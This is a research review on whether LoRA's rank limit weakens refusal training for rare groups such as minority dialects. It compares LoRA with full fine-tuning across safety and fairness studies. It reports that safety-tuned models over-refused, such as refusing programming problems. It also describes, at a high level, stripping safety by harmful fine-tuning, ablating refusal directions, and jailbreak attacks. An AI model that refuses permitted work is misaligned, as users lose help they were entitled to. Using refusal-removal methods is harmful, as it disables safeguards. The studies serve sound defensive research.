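Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, but it can leave the same kind of gap if training stops early. In the two-group example, each step of gradient descent multiplies the missing part of a group's correction by 1 − 2ηp, where η is the step size and p is the group's share of the prompts. With a step size of 0.1, that factor is 0.81 for the common group and 0.99 for the rare one. After 50 steps, about 60% of the rare group's correction is still missing (0.99⁵⁰), compared with about 0.003% of the common group's (0.81⁵⁰).

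| Update | Common group's error | Rare group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rank-1 update | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, 50 steps | below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning, 500 steps | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The errors in the table are squared, so a correction that is 60% missing appears as 0.37. By step 50, the average error has fallen by 98%, and a developer watching only that number would probably stop training. The common correction is 99% complete after 22 steps, while the rare one takes 459. More training closes this gap but doesn't reduce the error left by the best rank-1 update. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at only one point in training therefore can't show whether the remaining error comes from too little training or too low a rank.

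LoRA can also be slow to learn a correction even when its rank is high enough to represent it. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer linear model. The adapter's weights first turn towards the direction needed for the new task, and then the error shrinks. The time for each phase is inversely proportional to the size of the needed change, so a change half as large takes twice as long. If rare prompts make up a small share of the loss, the change needed for them is effectively small during optimisation, and the same delay would presumably apply. However, the theorem covers one correction at a time, so it doesn't describe two groups competing for the same adapter.

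Real adapters seem to leave some of their directions underused. In *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that in adapters for models that handle both images and text, the first few directions held most of each update's strength, and the imbalance grew during training. A rank-16 adapter may therefore work more like one with a much lower rank.

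It is harder to say whether the weak directions matter. An update would have this mix of dominant and weak directions if it had learned the common correction and part of the rare one, but also if the task needed only one main correction. When Gu and colleagues merged adapters from different tasks, they preserved more of what the adapters had learned by making all directions in each adapter equally strong. The weak directions may have held useful knowledge, or weakening the dominant directions may have reduced interference between the adapters. They didn't test rare groups.

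### A task can look almost rank one

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after LoRA training. Their model is a linear regression with an old task to preserve and a new task to learn. For a rank-r update:

loss ≥ C · (1 − r/s)₊

C is the average squared size of the outputs the new task requires. The plus sign means a negative value counts as zero. s is the stable rank of the matrix the new task requires, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if all the strength lies in one direction and 10 if ten directions are equally strong.

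A rank-r update can account for at most r singular values, and none of them exceeds the largest, so it can remove at most a share r/s of the loss, where s is the stable rank. If s is 10, a rank-1 update leaves at least 90% of the loss and a rank-5 update leaves at least half.

The theorem assumes that inputs are equally strong in every relevant direction, which corresponds to equally common groups. Two such groups with perpendicular corrections have a stable rank of 2, so a rank-1 update leaves at least half the loss. Applying the formula to unequal groups, as here, is only an illustration. Weighting the two groups by frequency gives squared singular values of 0.95 and 0.05, and so a stable rank of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. With C = 1, the bound at rank 1 is 0.05, which is exactly the error that the best rank-1 update leaves, all of it on the rare group.

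A task can thus look almost rank one on average and still contain a group that a rank-1 update does not correct at all. Splitting the rare 5% into twenty dialects, each with its own perpendicular correction, makes the problem worse without changing the stable rank. A rank-8 update can fit the common correction and seven of the rare ones. The remaining error adds up to 13 whole dialects, yet the average error is only 3.25%. The lower bound is zero here because the rank is larger than the stable rank. A low stable rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a small adapter works for every group, and neither does the good average refusal at rank 1 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman report for reasoning models.

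Raising the rank may make a model forget an earlier task. In the same linear model, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but overwrites the old one. LoRA can preserve the old task if its rank is no higher than the new task needs. Each unit of extra rank allows some damage, although the damage is small if the old task depends on many directions. Directions that rare groups need don't count as extra, so in this theory a developer could add them without harming the old task.

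### How much an adapter can store

Another way to judge whether an adapter is too small is to compare the amount of information it has to learn with its number of trainable parameters. Thinking Machines did this for a reinforcement learning run that trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields at most one bit of information, because the answer is either right or wrong, the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter on all the model's weight matrices has about 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten times that number. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

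Supervised training supplies more information, at most roughly one bit per token of the target answers, but a refusal dataset is still small. If it has 2,000 refusals averaging 100 tokens each, it contains at most about 200,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* suggests, as a very rough guide, that an adapter should have at least as many trained parameters as there are tokens in the target answers. A rank-1 adapter on the same model would have about 15 times that many. The margin shrinks if the refusals are mixed into a large collection of general instructions, because the adapter has to learn the whole collection.

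Adapters that run out of capacity keep learning, but more slowly. In supervised training by Thinking Machines, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on their rank, and then fell behind. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that an adapter's capacity for new facts is limited and increases with rank.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. On a very small model with 2.2 million weights, they found the following:

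| What the researchers trained | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|
| All weights | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.19 |

The rank-5 and rank-8 adapters have almost the same number of trained parameters, so the difference between them comes mainly from where they sit in the network. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers combine information across tokens. Thinking Machines also found that adapters on attention layers alone did worse than equally large adapters on feed-forward layers. Poor results from an attention-only adapter may therefore reflect its placement more than its rank.

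The same study is evidence against taking the two-group example literally. A rank-1 adapter on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences. The sequences had nothing in common, so each needed something like its own correction, and the linear example implies that a rank-1 update could make only one. But the adapter changed seven matrices in every layer, with nonlinear steps between them, and many rank-1 changes can evidently combine to produce hundreds of distinct responses. *LoRA Primer* goes further and calls the low-rank structure "not terribly important" compared with the number of trained parameters.

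Ample capacity doesn't guarantee that an adapter learns rare items, though. Tan and colleagues also hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the training data of a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million trainable parameters. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of each that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. The adapter had far more room than it needed, so it stored less of the rare numbers because it had trained on them too little. This is more like full fine-tuning stopped after 50 steps than like a rank limit. The researchers didn't repeat the test with full fine-tuning, which might well show a similar pattern.

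The model learned none of these numbers through reinforcement learning, because it never produced them by chance and so was never rewarded for them. Something similar could happen with refusals if a model almost never refuses harmful requests in some language, because its sampled answers would include few refusals to reward. That problem would affect both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Learning rates that imitate a rank effect

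The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the ratio appeared to be about 15, based on preliminary evidence. Because B starts at zero, changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown.

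According to *LoRA Primer*, people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that LoRA works poorly. In the two-group example, 50 steps of full fine-tuning with a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1 leave 38% of the common correction and 95% of the rare one missing. LoRA's training dynamics are more complicated, but an adapter trained at too low a rate could likewise fail on rare inputs because it hasn't learned enough yet. Safety experiments are prone to this problem because refusal datasets are small and the runs can be short. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, for example, used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although they gave LoRA twice as many passes through the data.

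Thinking Machines had no adequate theory for the factor of ten. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, traced much of it to the usual LoRA setup, which starts A with random values and B at zero. When they swapped these starting values and replaced the α/r multiplier with a constant, the best learning rate was about the same as for full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. Low rank therefore does not itself require the higher rate.

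The setup also affects comparisons between ranks. With a random A and a constant multiplier, the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts that the best learning rate halves each time the rank quadruples. A study that tests ranks 4, 16 and 64 at one learning rate would then train at least two of them at the wrong rate. Comparisons between versions of LoRA can be misleading for the same reason. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared nine variants with the original method and found that, with a suitable learning rate for each, the best results of all the methods were within 1 to 2% of each other. Batch size, the number of examples per training step, can also affect comparisons. Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank didn't help.

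Conclusions about rank can depend on how the learning rate is tuned. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model on those numbers to see whether it picked up the preference. Earlier work had reported that this happened most at intermediate ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect instead declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

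The strong effect at rank 1 is also a reason to doubt that low rank must hurt rare inputs. Asked for its favourite animal, the model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting an update favours simple solutions, which can spread well beyond the training data. In the two-group example, that would mean learning one correction for both groups even when the training data contain few examples from the rare group. The experiment measured a harmless preference, and the researchers chose the learning rates that produced it most strongly, so the result is weak evidence about refusal. If refusals spread in the same way, a model with a low-rank adapter might refuse more harmful requests in rare dialects than a fully fine-tuned one, and perhaps more harmless requests too.

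## How large an update does safety tuning need?

Models can learn to refuse from a very small update. In experiments by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, made models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as full fine-tuning. If a rank-1 update works for every kind of harmful request, LoRA's rank limit is no reason to expect failures on rare inputs. However, an update that worked only for common requests would score almost as well on the tests researchers have used.

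### Refusal training at rank 1

Teaching a model to reason by writing out long chains of thought before answering often weakens its earlier safety training. Retraining it to refuse harmful requests often reduces its reasoning ability, a loss known as the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could avoid this loss in three reasoning models: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Their training data paired each harmful request with a one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal.

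The safety tests used StrongREJECT, a set of 310 policy-violating requests, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. Another model, Llama Guard, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. On all three models, rank-1 LoRA in the feed-forward layers scored about as well on safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning performance close to the original. Full fine-tuning lost more accuracy in mathematics, science and programming.

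Full fine-tuning had also changed the weights in many more directions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of the change was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that most of these directions were unnecessary for refusal and disrupted weights needed for reasoning. Some of them may instead have helped with unusual requests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test unusual requests separately.

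The researchers then looked for the smallest update that would work on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and accuracy on a mathematics test and nearly the best on a science test. A higher rank could still make the model refuse more harmful requests but give a worse balance because it reduces reasoning ability more.

Adding LoRA to the attention layers made little difference. Each feed-forward layer in this model has three matrices. Training only the "up projection", which expands the activations, worked about as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training only the "down projection" did noticeably worse. Training only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 came close to training every layer, while training a block of 16 earlier or later layers did worse. A rank-1 update to one matrix in each of 16 layers trains only about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002%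 of the model.

Part of the reasoning loss under full fine-tuning may come from over-refusal. The training data contained no harmless requests, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully tuned model often refused programming problems. The two models may therefore not have been at comparable settings.

LoRA lost its advantage on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, where it no longer balanced safety and general ability well. The researchers suggest that updates disturb instruction following more easily than reasoning because it depends on fewer directions. But this model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model tested, so size could be the cause.

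### Restoring safety with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked how little training could repair a model that had lost its safety. They took chat models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained the damaged models for ten passes on a single example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal.

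| Model | Harmful requests answered originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

To explain this, the researchers examined the gradient of the training loss on a refusal. They split each matrix's gradient into separate directions using singular value decomposition. Across four models, the 20 strongest directions held 86 to 95% of the gradient's total squared strength. They also compared the gradient from one example with the average gradient from a set of 256:

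φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū)

The columns of U and Ū are the left singular vectors of the two gradients, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The score is 1 if one gradient's directions lie entirely within the other's and 0 if the two groups of directions are perpendicular. For three general-purpose refusals, the score ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, so one refusal changes the weights in much the same directions as the whole set.

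Any short example would produce some of the low-rank structure, because each token adds one rank-1 term to a matrix's gradient. A 40-token conversation can't produce a gradient of rank above 40. The similarity score also compares only left singular vectors, which in the usual layout of a weight matrix describe how the output changes. It omits the right singular vectors, which describe which inputs trigger the change and matter just as much for rare inputs. An English refusal and a Tamil refusal could therefore score close to 1 even if an update trained on the English one had no effect on Tamil prompts.

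The choice of example also mattered. A damaged Llama 2 model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Training it on one general refusal reduced this to between 0 and 0.3%, and a refusal about illegal activity reduced it to 0.6%. The rate fell only to 16.4% after a refusal about malware and to 15.2% after one about personal financial advice. This suggests that refusals on different subjects change the weights in different ways.

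Zhang and colleagues also chose their single training example from 256 candidates, looking for the one that would bring the model's responses to harmful prompts closest to those of the original model while preserving its performance on the new task. Most importantly, these models had learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, which probably suppressed that behaviour without erasing it. Reactivating a behaviour may take a much smaller update than teaching it.

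### Is there a low-rank safety subspace?

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models without training them further. They fine-tuned a safe model on 500 harmful answers and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones to get a "safety vector". They then ran 128 harmful prompts paired with refusals through the safe model to find the strongest directions in each matrix's output. They kept only the part of the safety vector that lay in those directions and added it to the damaged model. In one test, a Llama model refused 4% of harmful requests before the repair and 100% after it, and lost no accuracy on the classification task it had been learning.

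The subspace was only loosely low-rank. The method keeps enough directions in each matrix to reach a chosen share of the total information. At a 90% share, the proportions kept in two attention matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions.

Zhou and colleagues could also compensate for using fewer directions by weighting the strongest ones more heavily. When they added the selected part of the safety vector without reweighting, refusal approached 100% only if they kept more than 80% of the information. With 50%, they got similar results by multiplying the weight of the strongest directions by more than 2.5. A high average refusal rate therefore doesn't show how many directions an update covers. Extra strength can also cause over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues restored safety by adding the 20 strongest directions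 of the refusal gradient, but the model began refusing many harmless requests when they raised the strength above about 1.2 times the normal level.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, worked out which low-rank update should improve safety most. Let G be the gradient of a model's average safety score on harmful prompts, and let Gᵣ be its best rank-r approximation. Among all updates with rank at most r and Frobenius norm at most ρ, the one with the largest predicted improvement is:

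ΔW = ρ · Gᵣ / ‖Gᵣ‖

Because G is based on an average, the rank limit will tend to remove directions that are needed only for rare prompts, as in the two-group example.

Low-rank safety updates helped with some unusual prompts. Qi and colleagues estimated the gradient from 50 harmful prompts and applied a rank-32 safety update every 16 steps while training models on other tasks. They then tested the models on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and on four automated attacks. After training on mathematics, the average success rate of these attacks across four models was 10.5%, compared with 44.8% for the original models. The repeated updates can add up to a rank well above 32, so the result doesn't show that 32 directions are enough. The researchers also left out the 100 harmless examples in JailbreakBench, one of their main safety tests, so that test can't show whether the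 models refused more requests in general.

Researchers disagree about how stable and separate the safety directions are. Zhou and colleagues report that their subspace remains stable during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that theirs changed gradually, so they kept re-estimating it. One group measured activations and the other gradients, so both may be right. Zhou and colleagues also describe the subspace as isolated from the model's general abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the title of *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025).

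### One refusal direction or several?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that a rank-1 update may be enough because a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing it throughout the network stopped chat models from refusing most of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

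Later studies found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusal when added, and that prevent refusal when removed while leaving answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so intervening on one doesn't affect the other.

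Low-rank tuning may be enough even if several directions can each make a model refuse, because training needs to use only one of them. A rank limit would be a problem if different kinds of requests needed different directions.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. They fitted a linear map from the model's old activations to its new ones and ranked the directions of change by strength. The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker ones responded to particular framings, such as role-play and hypothetical stories. The researchers linked the sixth-strongest direction in layer 14 to recognising prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method.

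A tight rank limit might leave out weak directions like these, and the model could then fail on the framings that those directions help the model recognise. But the number of directions in the activations isn't the same as the rank of the weight update, because rank-1 changes in many layers can combine. Pan and colleagues didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at different ranks, so it is unclear whether a small adapter would lose the weaker directions.

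*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, vague questions and requests for things a model can't do. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

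Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of refusals, with some producing moral objections and others statements about the model's limits. The similar rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because at the reported strengths the models usually refused nearly all harmless prompts too. The researchers also split the activations into many simpler features and found a core shared by all the categories and a long tail specific to one or a few.

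On Llama 3, removing the direction for any one category made the model stop refusing 14.1 to 39.1% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 69.5%. On Gemma 2, the figures were 0 to 14.1% for the individual categories and 81.1% for the mixture. Each test removed only one direction, so the larger effect came from using a broader range of prompts. For a small adapter, the variety of the safety data may likewise matter more than the rank.

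These findings are compatible if recognising a harmful request and producing a refusal are partly separate steps. The same change to the model's output could then work for many kinds of request, and the harder part may be getting rare requests to trigger it.

A small update could be enough if the model already has an internal signal for harmful content, because training then only has to connect that signal to refusal. Pan and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may recognise toxic content before any safety tuning. A rank-1 update could then work in a dialect or language absent from the safety data, as long as the signal is active there. Where the signal is weak, full fine-tuning on the same data might fail too.

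### What the safety tests leave out

The studies that changed the weights tested mostly familiar kinds of harmful request.

| Study | Main tests of harmful requests | Tests with unusual framing |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | StrongREJECT, BeaverTails | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | HEx-PHI, AdvBench | Prompts containing a planted trigger |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdvBench, HarmfulQA, CatQA | 1,000 jailbreak prompts |
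| Qi and colleagues | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak and four automated attacks |

None of the four studies reports refusal rates by language or dialect. StrongREJECT, AdvBench and HEx-PHI are in English. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks, arguing that they require defences beyond safety tuning. Jailbreaks are also an imperfect substitute for other rare contexts, because people design them to defeat refusals, while someone who writes in a minority dialect is usually not trying to hide anything.

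Even when a test covers many topics, an average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few of them. CatQA contains 550 questions in 55 subcategories, or ten per subcategory if they are equal in size. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a repaired Qwen model refused 93% of the questions, so it answered about 38. Those failures could be scattered across the test, or they could include nearly every question in four subcategories, with the same average either way.

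Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model on jailbreak prompts with each method, then tested it on ordinary harmful requests from AdvBench and on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Treating the jailbreaks as the rare group gives these results:

| Further safety tuning | Refusal rate, AdvBench | Refusal rate, jailbreaks | Group gap |
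|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| LoRA | 99% | 91% | 8 points |

The difference in gaps is 2 points, which could easily be chance with 520 ordinary requests and 1,000 jailbreaks. The two sets don't contain equivalent requests, and jailbreaks weren't rare inputs, since the safety data included many of them. The models also weren't at comparable settings. Their scores on a test of instruction following fell from 81.65 to 35.01 after full fine-tuning and to 45.79 after LoRA, so both lost much of their usefulness, and the fully tuned model lost more.

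## Do groups fare worse under LoRA than under full fine-tuning?

Fairness researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across groups more carefully than safety researchers have. Of two studies from 2024, one found that low-rank LoRA left models more toxic and widened accuracy gaps, while the other found no consistent harm. Both used models that are several generations old, and neither measured refusal by dialect or language. Nobody appears to have repeated either study on current models, though work from 2025 and 2026 helps explain why their results differ.

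### Toxic completions and scarce labels

*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) tests whether LoRA removes unwanted behaviour as well as full fine-tuning does. The researchers gave Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B the openings of sentences about gender and sexual orientation, such as "She should work as a". Another language model, Tulu, identified the toxic completions and wrote five harmless alternatives for each. The researchers then tuned Llama-2 and OPT on these alternatives. LoRA at low ranks left most of the toxic behaviour in place, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. OPT showed a similar pattern on openings that mentioned race.

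Of the experiments in the two studies, this one most resembles safety tuning, because it was meant to stop a model from doing something. But the researchers counted toxic completions across all prompts together, so their result shows that LoRA did worse overall, not whether it did worse for some groups than for others.

The tuning and the test also appear to have used the same openings. If so, the low-rank models hadn't learned their training examples. Lack of capacity probably isn't the reason, since Tan and colleagues got a rank-1 adapter to memorise hundreds of random sequences. Too little training seems more likely, since Das and colleagues made one pass through the data, with 256 examples per step, and report one learning rate for the task, with no separate rate for LoRA.

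They offer a different explanation, that low-rank updates fail to absorb important information from the tuning data. They base this on how far each tuned model's word probabilities had moved from the original model's. The distance grew with rank and was much larger after full fine-tuning than after LoRA at any rank. A learning rate that was too low for LoRA would produce the same pattern.

In their other experiment, GPT-2, BERT and OPT learned to classify IMDb film reviews and sentences from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative. The two labels defined the groups, and the researchers made one group a minority by removing some of its training examples. The table shows the resulting gap in accuracy between the groups, in percentage points, for the setting they call "50/50".

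| Tuning method | GPT-2, SST2 | GPT-2, IMDb | OPT, SST2 | OPT, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19.5 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.8 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

For GPT-2 on SST2, the gap under LoRA at rank 2 was almost twice the gap under full fine-tuning. The rest of the table is less clear. Rank 8 did worse than rank 2 on SST2, rank 64 had a smaller gap than full fine-tuning on IMDb, and OPT showed little difference between methods. BERT gave stronger evidence than GPT-2, because its gap grew faster under LoRA than under full fine-tuning as the minority shrank. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

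The researchers cut the minority to 25, 50 or 75% of its original size, so "50/50" may mean a minority cut by half rather than a balanced dataset. The figures for OPT on IMDb are identical in the "50/50" and "25/75" settings, which may be a copying error, since the amount of minority data should differ.

The gap can widen without the minority doing worse. For GPT-2 on SST2, minority accuracy differed by only 1.8 points between rank 2 and full fine-tuning, while the gap widened by 8.6. If both figures come from the same runs, majority accuracy must have changed by at least 6.8 points, presumably upwards. On IMDb, the gap widened by 3.3 points and minority accuracy differed by 3.4, so there the gap probably widened because the minority did worse.

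A classifier that is unsure about a review can do fairly well on average by guessing the more common label, which raises accuracy on reviews with that label and lowers it on the others. Rare dialects are a different problem because the wording is unusual but the right response is the same as in standard English. A closer parallel to the review case would be a safety dataset with few refusals among many ordinary answers. A model poorly trained on it might answer too many harmful requests in every dialect.

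### No consistent harm at matched performance

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether LoRA had the same side effect that Tran and colleagues had found in pruning. They used two image models, ViT-Base and the stronger Swin-v2-Large, and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

The researchers trained the language models to detect hate speech in short texts, grouped by the religion, race, gender or sexuality that each text targeted. They trained the image models to predict age or gender from photographs of faces, grouped by race. They repeated the classification tests with five random seeds. They made sure that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance, which required a higher rank on some tasks.

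They compared accuracy for each group and calculated the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. For hate speech, the true positive rate is the share of hateful texts that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Using both rates serves the same purpose as measuring refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts.

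LoRA showed no consistent disadvantage. Accuracy for the worst-served group was generally about the same under both methods, and which one looked fairer could depend on the base model. On ViT-Base, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning because it lowered accuracy for Black people in age prediction and increased the equalised odds difference for Asian people in gender prediction. Both disadvantages disappeared on Swin-v2-Large. Ding and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model makes LoRA fairer, but two models that differ in both size and design are weak evidence for this.

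Rank had little effect. The researchers varied it from 0 to 768 for gender prediction on ViT-Base and from 1 to 4,096 for translation with Mistral. The upper limits equal the width of the models' internal representations, so LoRA is hardly restricted at those ranks. In gender prediction, neither accuracy nor fairness depended on the rank. However, recognising gender in photographs may be too easy to reveal the limits of low ranks. In translation, gender bias stayed nearly constant once the rank was high enough for good translations.

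Accuracy on the texts about religion didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of examples per group either. This comparison is weaker than the one by Das and colleagues, who changed the amount of data for the same group. Religions differ in how people write about them as well as in how often they appear, so a small group with easy examples could do better than a large group with hard ones.

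Ding and colleagues also looked for gender bias in generated text. They trained the language models to translate into English from Turkish, whose pronouns don't indicate gender. With balanced training data, models trained with either method used masculine and feminine pronouns about equally often. With stereotyped data, the models learned the stereotypes with both methods, though Llama-2 picked up less bias with LoRA.

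In another test, they trained the models on 50,000 restaurant and business reviews that gave little hint of the writer's gender, then asked them to guess it. When the question required a yes or no, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 favoured "Yes" for more than 99% of the reviews, while the LoRA version favoured "No" for 99%. This gap reflected each model's tendency to favour one word, not a huge difference in gender bias. Questions that directly compared the words "male" and "female" reduced the problem, and on those LoRA was no more biased than full fine-tuning.

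The study also tested whether an attacker could tell which examples a model had trained on. Models often memorise unusual examples, so the attack might succeed less often if a small adapter did not memorise them. On the photographs, LoRA was slightly more resistant to the attack than full fine-tuning, both overall and within racial groups. On the texts about religion, the two were roughly equal. Group size had no significant effect on resistance in either case.

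These results make a large, general disadvantage for LoRA unlikely on tasks of this kind. They are less informative about small effects or about groups the researchers didn't define, such as people who belong to two minorities at once. Ding and colleagues caution that "no evidence of unfairness does not imply evidence of fairness".

### What could explain the disagreement?

Ding and colleagues matched overall performance across tuning methods, while Das and colleagues describe no such step. Without matching, a poorly trained model can look unfair, or it can look fair because it does badly for everyone. *TabTune* (2025), a software library for tuning models on tables of data, reports an example of the second problem. Full fine-tuning of one model reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups from 0.29 to 0.055, but accuracy fell to 46%.

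Learning rates could explain much of the rest, because LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. A single low rate might also make low ranks look worse than high ones. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the best rate under one common setup is higher at lower ranks. A rate too low for LoRA in general would therefore be furthest below the best value at rank 2.

*BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on removing bias from preference training, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model with half a billion parameters. The training data contained a gender-related bias, and the learning rate was ten times higher for LoRA. A rank-32 adapter amplified the bias about as much as full fine-tuning did, scoring 0.95 and 0.99 on two measures, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning. A version of the training designed to remove the bias was also about equally effective, removing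 93% and 84% of it with LoRA and 90% and 79% with full fine-tuning. The comparison used one small model and one random seed, but it shows that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even when the aim is to change how a model treats a group.

Weak base models may explain some of the results, but they can't explain all of them. GPT-2 showed larger gaps than the bigger and newer OPT, and ViT-Base showed disadvantages that Swin-v2-Large did not. But Llama-2 7B, the largest model that Das and colleagues tested, still kept most of its toxic behaviour at low ranks.

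The purpose of the tuning also differed. Ding and colleagues chose tasks that don't teach a model to be fair, because they wanted to measure side effects. A method that changes the model very little could do well on such a test. The toxicity experiment by Das and colleagues required the model to change its behaviour, so a method that changed it very little would fail. Safety tuning also aims to change behaviour, which makes the toxicity experiment more relevant despite its weaker controls.

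LoRA can succeed at such tasks, though. *PRIDE* (2025) trained language models to be less biased against LGBTQ people. LoRA at default ranks reduced the bias significantly compared with the untuned models, while prompt tuning with ten added vectors made no significant difference. The study didn't test full fine-tuning, which might have reduced the bias more.

### When a group's share of the data matters

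Scarcity may have mattered in one study and not in the other because of how each defined its groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that a group's share of the tuning data matters only if the pretrained model represents that group differently from others.

They illustrate this with a network that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task. Tuning mostly on red digits barely affected accuracy on green ones, but tuning mostly on digits below five reduced accuracy on higher digits, because the network has to recognise a digit before it can tell whether it is odd.

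Their theorem covers models in which only the output layer changes. Take two versions of a model whose tuning data differ only in the share of each group. For any group a:

|accuracy₁(a) − accuracy₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁ − accuracy₂|

The last term is the difference in overall accuracy. The number ε measures how differently the model represents the groups among examples with the same correct label. It is 0 if the representations have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When ε is close to 0 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing a group's share can hardly affect its accuracy.

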